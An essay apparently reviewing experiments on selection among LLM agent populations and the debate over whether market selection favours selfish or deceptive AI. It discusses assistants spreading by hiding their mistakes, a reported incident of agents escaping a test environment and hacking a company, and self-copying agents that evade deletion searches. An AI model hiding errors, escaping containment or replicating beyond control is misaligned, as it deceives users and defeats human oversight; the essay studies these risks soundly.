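In the harshest condition, eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and one move in ten flipped by accident. The aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Without selection, an attitude takes over with a probability equal to its starting share, which was 67% here, and the aggressive agents exceeded that in only three of the twelve combinations. Accidental moves mostly removed the cooperators' advantage and gave the aggressors little advantage of their own.

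Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached a gloomier result. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that combined a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) with a collective or a selfish attitude. The assistants played 20-round games in random groups. Each user then compared payoffs with a random peer and might copy the peer's model and attitude, but not the assistant's exact strategy, which users seldom know. A user with the lowest possible payoff copied a peer with the highest only 73% of the time. Yet populations that played in the larger groups still ended up mostly selfish, with low total payoffs.

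Zúñiga Bolívar noticed the apparent conflict but did not settle whether the copying process or the population size explains it. The number of players in each game looks like a better explanation. Willis and colleagues kept the population and the copying rule the same when they moved from groups of four to groups of 64. In one of their games, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of that unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of it in a group of 64.

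Retaliation also works less well in large groups. Suppose a tenth of the population is selfish and everyone else contributes only while all the others do. A contributor has no selfish partners 90% of the time in a pair, 73% in a group of four, and about one time in 760 in a group of 64. Players in these games see only how many others contributed, so they cannot punish a selfish member without punishing everyone. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because cooperative agents spread when they retaliate against only the agent that defected and lose when their retaliation affects the whole group.

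### Fixed models in an evolving table

In these experiments, the researchers fix the attitudes in advance, and only each attitude's share of the population changes. The models themselves do not evolve. A single model's cooperation in a game is even weaker evidence about selection, because the model may cooperate whatever the payoffs are.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a ten-round game where six players start with 40 units each. In each round, a player can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool doesn't reach 120 units by the end, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units in total, an equal share of the target, at every value of p above zero. Four of the five also contributed when p was zero, although this could only lower their payoff. Several models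 could correctly say which choice had the higher payoff at a given p, but contributed about the same amount regardless.

Huynh and colleagues then used the models' measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. The result depended on population size. Suppose, for example, that p is 0.9 and one player contributes 18 while the other five contribute 20. The pool misses its target by 2, so the five expect 2 each and the shirker expects 2.2. If these six are the whole population, the shirker has the highest payoff and others copy it. In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, a player who contributes 20 meets the shirker only 17% of the time and averages 16.9, far more than the shirker's 2.2. With the models' measured payoffs, selection in a population of six favoured whichever model contributed least, and groups failed more often. In a population of 30, it favoured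 the model that contributed exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high.

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its equilibria unchanged, and the replicator equation follows the same path at a different speed. This scaling can, however, change how LLM agents play. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in five languages, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no payoff in the prompt was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more after reading that they were selfish than after reading that they were cooperative. The label "Claude with a selfish prompt" therefore refers to a different strategy for each scale and language,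 and the spread of the selfish prompt through a population may increase cooperation in some settings.

### A market in which prompts are inherited

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added inheritance with variation. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, answered one arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. They started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, and the model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

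In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote (a word or part of a word) cost 1. In a third condition there was no money, and the experimenters replaced two random agents each round. The averages over ten runs were:

| | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
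|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine for wrong answers** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Charge per token** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Random replacement** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, agents that wrote less made more money. They also got more sums wrong, so accuracy collapsed as a side effect. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

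The agents did not know how they earned money, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned these changes. Accuracy also seems to have risen in the random condition, where there was no selection, though ten runs are too few to be sure. This may be because the model tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them, and some of the rise to 94% may have the same cause. The fall to 10% went against this tendency, so it is clearer evidence of selection. An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had no random condition. In it, the more successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers, and cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o.

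Nobody in the token market checked the answers. If customers had refused to pay for wrong ones, the token market would have resembled the first market, so the result applies mainly to work that buyers can't or don't verify.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasoned that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development as competing companies and armies hand more decisions to AI and weaken their safety measures. His slides under the same title (Hendrycks, 2024) state the conclusion without "probably".

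Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. His examples include male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals, and many cases in which an AI takes over a person's job. A program can therefore be selfish while doing exactly what its developer and customers want. This makes his conclusion that selection favours selfish AIs easier to accept and much less frightening, because selfishness in this sense does not imply that a program will lie or seek power.

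Hendrycks also expects an agent told not to get caught breaking the law to do better in general than one told never to break it, because it can do everything the other can and sometimes more. In a game, though, having more options can be a disadvantage if others know about them. In the model by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, people who cooperate only with their own kind can resist defectors when preferences are visible, but not when they are hidden. Similarly, customers who can tell the two agents apart may hire only the law-abiding one. Hendrycks's argument is strong where customers cannot tell, and he expects some systems to succeed by merely appearing useful.

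The first premise also depends on the conditions of competition. Hendrycks accepts that selection sometimes favours cooperation, as among ants, but argues that AI development is not such a case. In the experiments above, aggressive agents usually lost to retaliating ones in pairs, but selfish assistants won in large groups. Huynh and colleagues mention a study in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed cooperative under selection between groups.

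Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments where biologists and economists would have used a model. Later experiments partly address this criticism, but the researchers chose the rules of competition, and the outcome changed with the rules.

### Domesticated or feral

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, quoted in *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), argued that AI needs no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. Hendrycks would answer that the selection comes later, once many systems compete. Boudry and Friederich dispute that this later process resembles natural selection closely enough, arguing that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent planners direct it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people choose which animals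 breed and can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

An article from Human Progress compares selection among AI agents to dog breeding. Breeders select strongly against dogs that attack people, but they have also deliberately bred some dogs to attack other animals. Selection therefore follows the wishes of whoever controls reproduction, and those wishes can be harmful. An army, for example, may want an aggressive AI agent.

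In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI may soon become *evolvable*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment (abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that many of their examples are breeding, including methods that repeatedly vary and select prompts and models. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out that he shares their fear of uncontrolled evolution and disputes only how close it is. They think uncertainty is a reason for precaution.

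They also object that people will have to judge complex systems by outward behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders did this for millennia without knowing any genetics. The token market suggests that his answer is too optimistic. The experimenters controlled every copy and set every price, but accuracy still collapsed because no price depended on it. Breeders can correct such a change if they notice it, but they have to be watching the right trait.

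Boudry goes further and argues that a language model cannot deceive in the biological sense, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is plausible for a single conversation, but less so for a line of products. If customers prefer an assistant that hides its mistakes, and developers keep the features customers prefer, then hiding mistakes helps the assistant spread without any intent on its part.

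### Whether AI markets meet the conditions

Hendrycks takes his conditions for natural selection from Lewontin, and they are close to those for a Darwinian population (variation, inheritance and differences in success). AI markets loosely meet these conditions, and Hendrycks points out that web browsers do too. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Google Chrome. Chrome won by offering features people wanted, such as tabs and pop-up blockers, so meeting the conditions does not determine which traits win.

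AI agents vary less than their number suggests. A million copies of one model with the same prompt are a single variant, like a million clones. At the level of models, selection can act on only a handful of companies' products, and accidents such as a funding problem or a bad launch can decide which survive. The prompts, tools and stored data that users add vary far more and are easy to copy, so if selection is already at work anywhere in AI markets, it is probably among these.

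Copying a model's parameters passes on its traits exactly, but a successor model is not an exact copy. Hendrycks counts the reuse of a design, dataset or training method as inheritance. Such reuse shows that some traits persist, but not that the dangerous ones do. A developer can keep the design and train away a tendency to deceive, so that the successor doesn't inherit it, however much it helped the older model sell.

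Fitness is also ambiguous, because it could mean how many copies of a model are running or how much the model contributes to later ones. A popular model may disappear in a day when its developer retires it, while a model that few people used may supply the method for its successors. The two measures can favour different traits, so anyone who claims that the market selects for some trait has to specify which measure they mean.

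The largest difference from nature is who does the copying. Users do it in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, and in the browser market rival firms did it too. Developers then design the successors with goals in mind. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its announcement of the paper by Müller and colleagues, warns that evolvable AI could improve by design without waiting for random mutations. This would make change faster, but designers who can aim for performance can also aim for safety. The more design determines the outcome, the less selection explains it, as with the shop that rules out most of its price lists in advance.

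Developers can also refuse to release a product that would sell, for example because a new model did badly in safety tests. Among animals, nothing holds back a successful mutant because of what it might do later. A decision to shelve a model would support Boudry and Friederich, since the developer would be choosing against its own product. But the company could still use the shelved model's methods in later models. Hendrycks's argument is about what happens after many such decisions, if rivals keep releasing models and take the customers.

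AI systems that copied themselves would remove the developer from the process. In response to Boudry's essay, one reader cited the 2026 incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that people can lose control of what agents do, but it would count as selection only if the agents that broke out also left more successors than those that did not.

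### What would count as evidence

The *Price equation*, which Hendrycks cites because it does not refer to genes, can be used to compare the effects of selection and design. It divides the change in a trait's average into a part due to some variants spreading more than others and a part due to successors differing from their predecessors.

Suppose two assistants have equally many users. One hides its mistakes 10% of the time and the other 30%, an average of 20%. The second seems more reliable, so its share of users grows to 60%, which raises the average to 22%. Both developers then release successors that hide mistakes half as often, and the average falls to 11%. Selection raised the average by 2 points, and the developers' changes then lowered it by 11. Selection would be overriding the developers' intentions if they tried to reduce the trait but its spread raised the average by more than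 their changes lowered it.

Such a measurement needs a comparison without selection, like the random replacement in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, because successors can drift in one direction for reasons unrelated to success. It also needs to follow the developers. If a company stops correcting a fault because the corrected product loses customers, market selection has changed what the company intends. Evidence of this would be companies under heavy competition abandoning the correction while similar companies under less pressure keep it. In OpenAI's case, it would be a later release with the same fault, after rivals had gained from releasing theirs.

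Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a repeatable way to determine when a deployment of systems that copy themselves can evolve enough to need controls. An obvious measure is the number of surviving copies that each copy leaves. Suppose every unauthorised copy of an agent is replaced each week by ten new ones, and a weekly search deletes 95% of them. Each copy then leaves half a survivor on average, and the line dies out. A variant that the search finds only 80% of the time leaves two survivors per copy and doubles every week. According to the HUN-REN Centre's announcement, human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". In this example, imperfect control is enough to end a line of copies, but only if it leaves a margin for variants that are harder to find.
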